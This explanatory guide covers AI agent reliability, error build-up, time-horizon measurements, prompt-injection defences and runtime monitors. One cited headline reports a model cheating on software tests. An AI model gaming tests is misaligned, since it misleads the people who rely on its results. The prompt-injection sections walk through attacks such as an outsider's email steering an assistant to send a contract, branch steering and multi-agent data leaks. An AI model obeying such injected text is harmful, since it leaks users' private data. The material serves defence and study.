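The help desk can first protect itself by pinning the model, that is, requesting a fixed version by its full name instead of a general name that moves to each new release. It should store that name with every answer. Pinning prevents announced upgrades from taking effect unexpectedly, but the provider's filters, hardware and hidden instructions may still change. Providers also retire old versions, so the company will eventually have to switch. Only a company that runs an open-weight model itself can keep the version, filters, hardware and instructions all constant.

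Before it changes versions, the company can run a regression test, which checks whether something that used to work still does. For the help desk, the test uses past tickets whose labels people have confirmed. The release process can block a new version, or a change to the instructions, if the success rate falls too far or if any report of a stolen password ends up in the wrong queue. The test should compare labels rather than whole texts, since even an unchanged model produced 80 versions of an answer about Feynman. The company can also run the test every night on the pinned version, which can reveal a silent update. It can't block such an update, but it can send tickets to people or to another model until it knows more.

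Small test sets miss even large drops in quality. Suppose the old version labels 95% of tickets correctly and the new one 90%, which doubles the number of errors. With 20 tickets, the expected scores are 19 and 18, and the worse version has a 12% chance of getting all 20 right. For two separate sets of independent runs, the usual approximation for the number of runs per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

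where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With 0.95 and 0.90, n is about 430 per version. Detecting a drop to 92.5% would take almost 1,500.

The company sometimes needs fewer runs. If long records already establish the old rate as 95% and the company only wants to detect a fall, fewer than 200 runs of the new version are enough. Running both versions on the same tickets also reduces the number needed, because most tickets are easy for both and only those where the results differ provide evidence. If the new version fails on 7% of tickets that the old one got right, and fixes 2% that it got wrong, the company would need about 280 tickets to detect the difference.

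The 280 tickets have to be different. Running 28 tickets ten times each also gives 280 results, but if the model always fails on one of them, that single ticket accounts for ten failures. Repeated runs measure how often the model gets a particular ticket right, which the help desk also needs to know for a report of a stolen password.

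## How do errors build up over many model calls?

If a help desk's model labels 95% of tickets correctly, each error puts one ticket in the wrong queue. An agent that settles a refund dispute may need 20 model calls in a row to find the order, read the contract, compare dates and so on, and one wrong step can spoil the result. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and all n steps have to succeed, the task succeeds with probability

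P = pⁿ

With p = 0.95 and n = 20, P is only 36%.

Checking each step helps a lot. Suppose a check catches 80% of errors, never rejects a correct step and allows one retry. A step succeeds on the first attempt 95% of the time and on the retry another 3.8% of the time (0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95). This raises the success rate to 98.8% for each step and about 79% for the whole task. Most remaining failures come from errors the check missed, so even unlimited retries would raise the task's success rate only to 81%. A check that caught 95% of errors would raise it to 91% with a single retry.

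The company could instead check only the final result and repeat the whole task if the check fails. If the check again catches 80% of errors and the company allows one retry, the task succeeds 54% of the time, because the second attempt is as likely to go wrong as the first.

### Errors that cluster

These figures are correct only if every step of every task is equally difficult. Suppose instead that half the disputes are simple and the agent gets every step of them right, while in the difficult half it gets each step right 90% of the time. Its average accuracy is still 95% per step, but it finishes all the simple disputes and 12% of the difficult ones. That is 56% overall, compared with the 36% a company would predict from the average alone.

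Fewer disputes fail when errors cluster, because a dispute that has already failed can't fail again. In 1,000 disputes of 20 steps each, the agent makes about 1,000 errors either way. Those errors spoil about 640 disputes when every step is equally difficult, and about 440 when they cluster in the more difficult half of the disputes.

Clustered errors, however, hurt a system that relies on redundancy. If three models answer the same question, each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 99.3% of the time. If all three fail on the same questions, the vote is right only 95% of the time, so the two extra calls add cost but no accuracy. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes making agents reliable through redundancy and consensus, but voters can share errors, as judges often do. A retry doesn't help either if the agent misreads a clause in the contract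 the same way again.

### Models that see their own mistakes

The chance of an error can also change during a task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. Models received a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

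They first rearranged the chain formula to give the longest task that a model can finish with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets 99% of steps right can do about 69 steps before its chance of a perfect run falls to 50%. At 99.5%, it can do 138. The model can finish tasks twice as long, but a benchmark of single steps would show an improvement of only half a percentage point.

All but the two smallest models in the main test got the first step right almost every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error when it answered without intermediate reasoning. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. Carried-over errors alone don't explain this drop, because a turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

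Models might do worse because the context gets longer, or because it contains their own earlier mistakes. To separate these two explanations, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

Length alone explained part of the decline, since accuracy fell somewhat even when every earlier answer was correct. This effect almost disappeared in models with more than 200 billion parameters. But even the largest models made more new errors when the researchers inserted more errors. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because training rewards a model for predicting the most likely continuation, and after a series of wrong sums, another wrong sum is likely.

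When the Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing old turns from the context helped models that didn't reason, but an agent can do this only if it no longer needs the information in those turns. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals gave mixed results, because the rechecks filled up the context and contained mistakes of their own. Majority voting helped only slightly.

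Reasoning also let models do far more steps in one turn. At an accuracy of at least 80%, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in a single answer and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, while large models that answered without reasoning could add no more than six. By the chain formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. These are 2025 models, and a program would do the sums perfectly, so the experiment is more useful for showing how errors build up than for its exact figures.

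Self-conditioning may still affect agents in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game) resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective. An agent that repeats a failed search may be copying its earlier mistake, or it may be unable to produce a better search.

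### Recovering from a mistake

An agent also sees the results of its actions, so it can sometimes correct an error that would make a simple chain fail. If the refund agent searches for a misspelt customer name and gets no results, it can try another spelling. If it makes an error in 5% of steps but repairs 80% of those errors before they do any damage, 1% of steps leave an unrepaired error, and all 20 steps succeed 82% of the time. Robots that replan after each new camera image benefit similarly.

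An agent can recover from an error only if it can see a sign of the error and has some way to undo it. If a search returns the wrong customer with the same name, the record looks normal, and once the agent has refunded that customer, it may not be able to get the money back. The word-and-number test doesn't measure recovery, since one wrong total ends a perfect run even if the model later corrects it. The test may therefore underestimate agents on tasks where mistakes are easy to undo.

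### Is the failure rate constant?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives agents software tasks and estimates how long each one takes a skilled person. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next moment, given success so far, the hazard rate. If it is constant, the probability of finishing a task that takes a person time t is

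S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

T is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, which Ord compares to the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with a half-life of one hour finishes 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. It finishes 80% of tasks about a third as long as T, 90% of those about a seventh as long, and 99% of those about a seventieth as long.

The formula fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable number. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks and 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks. The second length is about a quarter of the first, while the formula predicts a third, but Ord considered the difference within the margin of error. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that all have to succeed, and that agents weren't good at recovering from errors.

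People's success rates declined more slowly as tasks got longer. They completed about 50% of 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of 12-hour tasks, whereas a constant hazard predicts 6% at 12 hours. They may have been better at correcting mistakes, although Ord notes that a mixture of more and less able people would produce the same pattern.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord withdrew the hypothesis that the hazard is constant. Other analysts had fitted a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to rise or fall over time, and found that it fell for leading models. An agent with a falling hazard does better on tasks longer than T, and worse on shorter ones, than a constant hazard would predict.

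Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curve can't support this conclusion because tasks differ in difficulty. In the refund example, 5% of disputes fail at the first step. By the twentieth, most of the difficult ones have failed and simple ones make up 88% of those left, so only about 1.2% of the remaining disputes fail at that step. The overall failure rate per step has fallen by three quarters, although each dispute's own rate stayed constant. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

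Repeated runs of the same task can help test whether the risk of failure per minute is constant within each task. If it is, four runs of a 15-minute task carry the same risk as one run of a one-hour task. The task length at which all four runs succeed half the time should then be a quarter of the length at which a single run does. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data that found it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, which suggests that the risk of failure grows faster than the length of the task.

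Zhao's own tests also found a rising hazard, but not consistently. In METR's older data, all five leading models showed one. In the newer data, nine of ten models did in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao included only tasks that people had actually been timed on. No model in either set clearly showed a falling hazard.

A rising hazard could mean that errors make further errors more likely, as in the experiments by Sinha and colleagues. It could also mean that a task that takes a person eight hours is more than eight times as difficult for a model as a one-hour task. METR's data can't distinguish these explanations because each task appears at only one length. The tests also assume that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Ord's original formula still gives a convenient first estimate, but why agents fail on long tasks is an open question.

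### Half the time and four times out of five

An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates it by normally giving an agent six attempts at each task and fitting a curve to its success rate against human completion time. The 50% horizon is the completion time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the same curve gives an 80% horizon.

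The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Blockchain News gives its 80% horizon as three hours and six minutes, whereas a constant hazard would imply about five hours. So a company that can accept one failure in five, but not one in two, has to choose tasks no more than about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon.

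METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long the agent works, which is usually much less. The people METR timed were skilled but new to the project, so an employee who knows the code might finish a "16-hour" task much sooner.

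METR's tasks are mostly software problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and horizons can be very different for other kinds of work. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November 2026, added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse where the work required judgement. METR's staff didn't consider any of the new evaluations that models designed useful.

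METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. An estimate from the Mythos figures depends on the curve used. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of 14 minutes, while the type of curve METR uses, drawn through both reported figures, gives about four minutes. A company that needs 99% reliability has to measure it on its own tasks.

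A 50% success rate can also include both tasks that a model always completes and tasks that it always fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help only with the last group.

### Succeeding in every attempt

Researchers measure this kind of reliability with pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed. Its counterpart, pass@k, is the probability that at least one succeeds, which is the coverage of k candidates. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes how to estimate both from repeated runs. If an agent succeeds in c of m runs, the estimate of pass^k is the share of all groups of k runs in which every run succeeded:

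pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successful ones. With eight successes in ten runs, the estimate of pass^3 is 56/120, or 47%. The estimate of pass@3 is 100%, because only two runs failed and any three must therefore include a success. For a benchmark, researchers average these estimates over all tasks.

A benchmark's average success rate isn't enough to calculate pass^k. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that pass^k equals the single-run success rate to the power k only if attempts are independent. Like the coverage formula, this rule applies to each task separately, not to the average across tasks. If an agent always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the others, its average success rate and its pass^20 are both 50%.

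*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks that involve changing stored records. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of single attempts, and its estimated chance of succeeding in all 20 attempts at a task (pass^20) was 46.9%. If every task had been equally difficult, a 58.3% success rate would have given a pass^20 of about 0.002%. So most of Astra's successes came from tasks that it solved almost every time.

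The ranking of models depends on the measure. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts (pass@20), more than any other model, but solved only 17.6% in all 20 (pass^20). Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol had a pass@20 of 86.8% and a pass^20 of 22.0%. Kimi-K3's high pass@20 is valuable if a company can safely test several candidate results and keep one that works, but pass^20 matters more if the agent changes real customer records, because a failed attempt may already have done damage.

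*SWE Atlas* (2026) found that programming agents' scores fell by a factor of two to three when all three attempts at a task had to succeed instead of at least one.

Agents can also reach the same result in different ways. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures how consistently repeated runs succeed or fail, whether they take similar actions in a similar order, and how much their costs vary. If the refund agent reaches the right decision through a different series of database queries each time, an auditor has more to examine. If its cost varies from ten cents to five dollars, the company can't easily set a budget. But an agent that always fails gets a perfect score for consistent outcomes, so these measures are useful only alongside the success rate.

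### When several agents work together

A company can divide a long task among several agents, with one planning the work, another carrying it out and a third reviewing it. The reviewer may catch errors, but every handover is another step that can fail. If each of three handovers passes on all the necessary information 97% of the time, all three do so only 91% of the time.

Cemri and colleagues (2025) used grounded theory to study how such systems fail, deriving categories from the records instead of starting with a fixed list. They found 14 kinds of failure in three groups. The shares below come from *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), and the examples come from *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses the same classification.

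| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and design | 41.8% | An agent disobeys the task instructions, repeats a completed step or loses track of the earlier conversation |
| Coordination between agents | 36.9% | An agent ignores another's input, withholds information or doesn't ask about an unclear request |
| Checking the result | 21.3% | An agent stops too early, skips a check or approves a wrong result |

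Design and coordination together account for 79% of the failures, but better design wouldn't necessarily prevent all of these. The failures classified as design problems include disobeying instructions and repeating steps, which a single model can do even when its instructions are clear, so a better model might prevent some of them.

Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone won't be enough, because even capable agents can fail in a badly organised group. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that they also tried clearer roles and better coordination between agents in the first version of their study, which covered 150 tasks, but that these changes didn't solve the problem.

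The percentages may not apply to other systems. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* attributes them to an analysis of just over 200 records from seven frameworks, while *The Six Sigma Agent* describes a dataset from the same project with more than 1,600. The percentages are shares of failures, so they don't measure how often the systems failed. In the agent runs in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, coordination accounted for a similar 32.3% of failures, and repeated steps alone for 15.7%.

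Agents that belong to different organisations have further problems. The invoice company's agent might have to settle a disputed bill with a supplier's agent, and neither can read the other's files. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that some failures in the classification by Cemri and colleagues don't arise here, because they presuppose a shared process. Others, such as failing to ask for clarification, become more serious. There are also new failures, such as an agent not discovering that another agent has the ability it needs.

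## What happens when a model reads untrusted text or its output is executed?

When one company's agent settles a disputed bill with another company's agent, it has to read text that an outsider wrote. A prompt injection is outside text that the model follows as if it were an instruction. Most of the errors described so far happen by chance, but an attacker causes this one on purpose and can keep trying until it works.

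### Instructions and data in one stream

Suppose an office worker has an AI assistant that reads her email, searches her files and sends replies. When she asks for a summary of today's messages, the program joins the developer's instructions, her request and the messages into one context, and the model calculates each new token from all of it. The program can mark where each message starts and ends, but the marks are tokens like any others. If a stranger emails her asking for a copy of a contract, the model may treat the request as part of its task and call the tool that sends email.

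Databases have a similar weakness if developers are careless. If a website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, a visitor can type something that the database runs as a command. Engineers call this SQL injection, after the language of the commands. Parameterised queries prevent it because the program sends the visitor's text separately from the command, which has a gap where the text belongs, and the database never interprets that text as a command.

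Language models do not reliably separate instructions from data. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares them to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable. He therefore advises developers to limit what the system can do when an injection succeeds.

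### Three conditions for data theft

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three properties that together let an outsider steal data, all of which the email assistant has: access to private data, exposure to outsiders' text, and a way to send information out.

Removing any one of them prevents the theft. If the assistant can't open private files or old messages, a stranger's text can't make it send them. If it reads only text that the worker wrote herself, the stranger's text never reaches the model. If it can only show text on her screen, it can't send the contract to anyone else. Developers can easily misjudge whether a system can send information out, because any request to an outside server can carry data, even one that only loads a picture.

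Other kinds of harm need fewer conditions. An assistant that reads strangers' messages and can delete calendar entries could do damage even without access to secrets or an outside connection.

The task often requires one of the three properties. Lecture slides from UT Austin give the example of a tool that reviews code from strangers, which has to read that code to be useful. The developer can still hide all passwords from the tool or cut its network connection. For such cases, David C passes on the rule that while a model processes somebody's text, it should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no access to the worker's files.

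### Planning before reading

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build agents so that text from outsiders can't freely trigger harmful actions, even if the model is easy to fool. In the strictest of these, the model only picks an action from a fixed list and never reads the result. A shop's chatbot could work this way if it only had to link customers to their last order or password settings.

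A more flexible agent makes a fixed plan before it reads anything from outsiders. Suppose the office worker asks the agent to email today's schedule to her boss. The model receives only her request and plans two steps, reading today's calendar and emailing the result to the boss's address. Ordinary code enforces the plan. The model then reads the calendar to write the email. A stranger's invitation in the calendar can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can change what the email says, so the boss might receive a false schedule.

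A fixed plan also protects less when it contains powerful tools. If the plan allows the assistant to search for files and move them, a hostile file could still cause it to move private documents to a shared drive.

For some tasks, the system can isolate each document. Suppose the invoice company wants to send this month's invoices to its accountants. It can make a separate model call for each file to check whether it contains an invoice, and allow only "yes" or "no" as output. Ordinary code collects the files marked "yes", and another model call writes the email without reading any of them. Text in a hostile file can cause that file to be sent to the accountants, but it can't affect what happens to the other files.

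When the answer has to be free text, a system can use two models. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text, and the program stores its results in named variables. A planning model, which has tools, can refer to these variables but never receives their contents or the untrusted text. For example, it can tell the program to show the user the variable "summary".

This arrangement is still vulnerable to altered data. Suppose the worker asks the assistant to send Bob a document, using the address in the meeting notes. If an outsider has changed the notes, the quarantined model may return the outsider's address. The program then carries out the plan as intended but sends the document to the outsider.

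### Tracking where each value came from

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues presented CaMeL, a system that fixes this weakness by recording the origin of every value. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes how it works. For Bob's document, it would proceed as follows:

1. The planning model receives only the worker's request and writes a short program.
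2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and fetches the meeting notes.
3. The quarantined model finds Bob's address in the notes and has to return it in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from the notes, which are untrusted.
5. Before sending the document, the interpreter applies a policy, for example that email may go only to known addresses. If the address is unknown, it asks the worker.

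Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present a related system from Microsoft, called FIDES. It attaches labels to data that record how trustworthy and how secret they are. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain how such labels combine. If a value z comes from x and y, its label is

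ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

The symbol ⊔ combines two labels into one that is at least as restrictive as either. For trust, anything that comes partly from untrusted text is untrusted. For secrecy, each label lists the permitted readers, and the combined label keeps only the readers on both lists. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dan may read another, only Ben and Carla may receive a summary of both.

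These checks are exact, but they enforce only the written policies. If the policy allows any email to Bob, altered notes could still make the assistant send him the wrong document. Somebody also has to write and update the policies. Willison worries that people who receive too many approval requests will start to approve everything.

### What the isolation costs

A protected agent can't complete some ordinary tasks. If the worker says "do what this email asks", the steps are in the untrusted text, so the planning model can't write them in advance.

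Kolluri and colleagues report that defences like CaMeL and FIDES reduce task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. They argue that this comparison leaves out the approvals people give in practice. The protected agents had to finish tasks without any human approval, while the unprotected agents could act as though a person had approved every action. Many real agents ask for approval before important actions, and a system that tracks labels can skip that request when an action obeys the policy.

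The paper's own agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and takes the policies into account while planning. On AgentDojo, it needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES. One reason is that it can ask the user to approve a piece of text instead of each action. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can approve the email once, and the agent carries out all ten. But a user who approves the email without reading it carefully also approves anything hostile in the list.

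Isolation is harder when an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, because its next click normally depends on what has just appeared. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write out in advance what to do for each screen that might appear. The average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks.

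The protected agent reportedly kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. The figure comes from 109 tasks that an unprotected agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved. The protected agent solved 62 of them in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on the first attempt. The 28% figure is more realistic because an office worker would usually get only one attempt.

The fixed plan also doesn't stop every attack on these agents. A web page can contain a false button that leads the program into a branch the planner wrote for another purpose. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, and their own attacks of this kind got past the extra checks they added. Policies are hard to apply to these agents because a click, unlike a tool that sends email, has no clear meaning on its own. The same click can open a menu or confirm a payment, depending on what is under the pointer.

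Guarantees can also fail when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database, one coordinated the work, and one sent messages. When the database contained hostile text, the first two still followed their original plans. But the coordinating agent put a summary of the data into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and sent the data to an outsider.

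The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On a benchmark adapted from AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Protecting each agent separately gave no guarantee for the whole system, but it still stopped most attacks in the test. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

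### Training models to ignore injected instructions

Developers can instead train the model to follow the user and ignore instructions in other text. This doesn't restrict the agent's tools or plans, so it is much easier to add to an existing product. Attacks succeed less often after this training, but nothing in the system guarantees that the model will ignore instructions in other text.

*Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) measured the effect of a training method called SecAlign on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. After training, the model carried out an injected instruction in 0.7% of cases, down from 49.1%, but it ignored part of the data in 26.1% of cases, up from 7.7%. For example, if the office worker asks for a translation of an email that says "please bring your passport", a model that has learned to ignore instructions might leave that sentence out. Overall, the share of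 the data that the model handled correctly still rose from 50.2% to 67.0%.

Even a 0.7% success rate may be too high, because an outsider, like the seller with the tampered photo, can keep trying. At that rate, at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed about half the time.

The rate also varies greatly between models. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested five models on three groups of AgentDojo tasks, using both a fixed set of attacks and attacks generated for the test. It also measured the effect of adding a reminder to the prompt.

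| Share of attacks that succeeded | Fixed, no defence | Fixed, with reminder | Generated, no defence | Generated, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% | 39.3% | 52.4% | 40.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4% | 45.0% | 34.7% | 29.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 22.6% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.9% | 0.8% | 8.7% | 2.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 1.0% |

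The reminder had little effect on ordinary tasks, changing the success rate by at most 3.5 percentage points. But a rate of zero on fixed attacks can give false confidence. With the reminder, Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted all the fixed attacks but still failed against 1% of the generated ones. The models tested are smaller and cheaper than their developers' strongest models, so these rates may not apply to the strongest ones.

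*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found the same problem when comparing defences. No attack from an existing set succeeded, even without a defence, because the underlying model was recent. On newly generated cases, 17.5% of attacks succeeded both without a defence and with a 70-billion-parameter model trained with SecAlign. CaMeL reduced this to 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. With a filter called PromptArmor, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. These figures are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases, so CaMeL and PromptArmor may have differed by only two successful attacks.

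*INFUSE* (2026) tested agents that work by typing commands to an operating system, and found that only a defence inside the model measurably helped. It also tested two defences outside the model, one modelled on CaMeL and the other, Progent, which restricts an agent's privileges. Neither measurably reduced the success of attacks, and Progent cut task completion by 64% to 75% for three of the four models with data. Both were adapted for the test, so the result doesn't refute the original designs, but it does show that a company can't assume a published guarantee will still hold when it adapts the design to other tools.

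Ordinary code can give strong protection when programmers can specify exactly what it should look for. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against attackers who tried to extract secrets placed in a model's context. A filter on the model's output prevented every leak in 15,000 attacks. If the attacks were independent, the true leak rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 1 in 5,000. Defences that relied on the model's own behaviour all leaked, even in combination, although combining them made the leaks less severe. A filter can recognise a known password much more easily than a reworded confidential plan.

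### Running code that a model wrote

A system can also do harm by executing a model's output. Suppose the office worker asks the assistant to sort last month's attachments into folders, and the model writes a short program to do it. The program might delete files by mistake, or a hostile attachment might have influenced what the model wrote.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. For this task, it could block all network connections and let the program read and write only in the attachments folder. A program that tried to open the worker's password file, whether by mistake or because of an attack, would then fail. The developer has to set these limits for each task and, following the principle of least privilege, allow only what the task needs.

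Least privilege applies to tools as well. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a common command for finding files can also run other programs, so they recommend giving the agent a tool that can only search. They also recommend that an agent never have more access than its user, so that a person who asks about a colleague's calendar can't use the agent to read private entries.

A sandbox doesn't control what a program does with data it is allowed to read. A program that analyses salaries in a company database could put individual salaries into a chart, and anyone who receives the chart could read them.

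Static analysis looks for flaws in code without running it. A scanner can recognise a password written into a program or a database command built by pasting in a visitor's text. Egli and Balebako (2026) note in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated Code* that static analysis misses problems that depend on the program's context or on how it behaves when it runs. For example, a refund program may pay any account number it receives. A scanner can't tell that the account should belong to the customer, because that rule is nowhere in the code.

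Nobody has established a general rate at which generated code contains security flaws. The studies that Egli and Balebako review have conflicting results on whether models write less secure code than people do. In one experiment, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one. In a randomised trial with novice programmers, an assistant slightly improved how well the code worked and didn't make it less secure.

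Larger comparisons don't settle the question, because people and models often had different tasks. One study analysed more than 500,000 code samples, but the models received descriptions taken from finished human programs. Another gave both sides the same 72 tasks, but one person wrote all the human code.

A company therefore has to measure how often programs generated with its own model and tasks have serious flaws. If 10% of them do and a scanner finds 60% of the flawed programs, four in every 100 programs would pass the scan with a serious flaw. The sandbox would have to limit the damage from those four.

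The company can reduce the damage further by making actions reversible. The assistant can move messages to a bin that keeps them for 30 days instead of deleting them, save replies as drafts, and copy a folder before sorting it. The worker then only has to approve actions she can't undo, such as sending a contract or making a payment. With fewer requests to approve, she is also more likely to read each one.

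## How can a system stay safe when one part is unpredictable?

A sandbox limits the damage a model-written program can do, even if nobody knows in advance what the model will write. Engineers use a similar idea for aircraft and robots. An unpredictable component controls the machine most of the time, and a simpler one takes over before the machine reaches a situation it can't recover from.

### Monitors and fallbacks

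Engineers use the term runtime assurance for keeping a system safe when one part is unpredictable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a common design, the Simplex architecture, which adds a monitor and a fallback controller to the primary controller. The monitor checks whether the machine is about to leave its safe region. If it is, the fallback controller, which is simple enough for engineers to verify, takes over.

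Suppose a generative policy drives a warehouse robot towards a wall at speed v. The brakes slow the robot at a rate b, and a time t passes between the monitor's decision and the moment the brakes start to work. To stop, the robot needs a distance of

D = v²/(2b) + vt

The first term is the braking distance and the second is the reaction distance. At 2 metres per second, with b = 2 m/s² and t = 0.2 seconds, they are 1 metre and 0.4 metres, so D is 1.4 metres.

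Every 0.2 seconds, the policy proposes an action, and the monitor calculates where the robot would be afterwards and how fast it would be moving. If the robot is 1.9 metres from the wall and the policy proposes to keep the same speed, the robot will be 1.5 metres away after the action. It needs 1.4 metres to stop, so the monitor allows the action. If the policy proposes the same again, the robot would end up 1.1 metres from the wall, too close to stop in time. The monitor rejects the action and brakes, and the robot stops 10 cm from the wall.

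If the policy had instead proposed accelerating to 2.4 m/s at the start, the robot would then have been 1.46 metres from the wall and needed 1.92 metres to stop. Even with full braking, it would have hit the wall at about 1.4 m/s. The monitor therefore has to reject this action while the robot is still 1.9 metres away.

The safe region contains only the states from which the fallback can still prevent a crash. Checking only that the robot hasn't hit the wall is not enough. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and traveling toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't crashed, but it can no longer avoid crashing.

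The monitor doesn't depend on how the primary controller works, so engineers can replace the controller without verifying the monitor and fallback again, as long as the brakes, sensors and surroundings stay the same. The primary controller can even be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system called Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

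Switching to full braking can be unnecessarily abrupt. A system can instead use a shield, which changes the policy's proposed action as little as possible, for example by holding the robot at its current speed rather than letting it accelerate. A simple switch can also make the robot alternate rapidly between driving and braking at the edge of the safe region. Engineers can prevent this by keeping the fallback in control until the robot meets a separate condition, such as a complete stop.

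### Three assumptions

Runtime assurance keeps a machine safe only under three assumptions:

- Engineers can define the safe region.
- The monitor can trust its sensors.
- The fallback works from every state in which it may take over.

For the robot and the wall, one formula gives the safe region, but the result is only as accurate as the numbers used in it. If water on the floor halves the braking rate, the robot needs 2.4 metres to stop instead of 1.4. A monitor that doesn't account for this would brake too late, and the robot would hit the wall at about 1.3 m/s. Engineers can use the worst braking rate they expect, but the robot will then slow down earlier on dry floors too.

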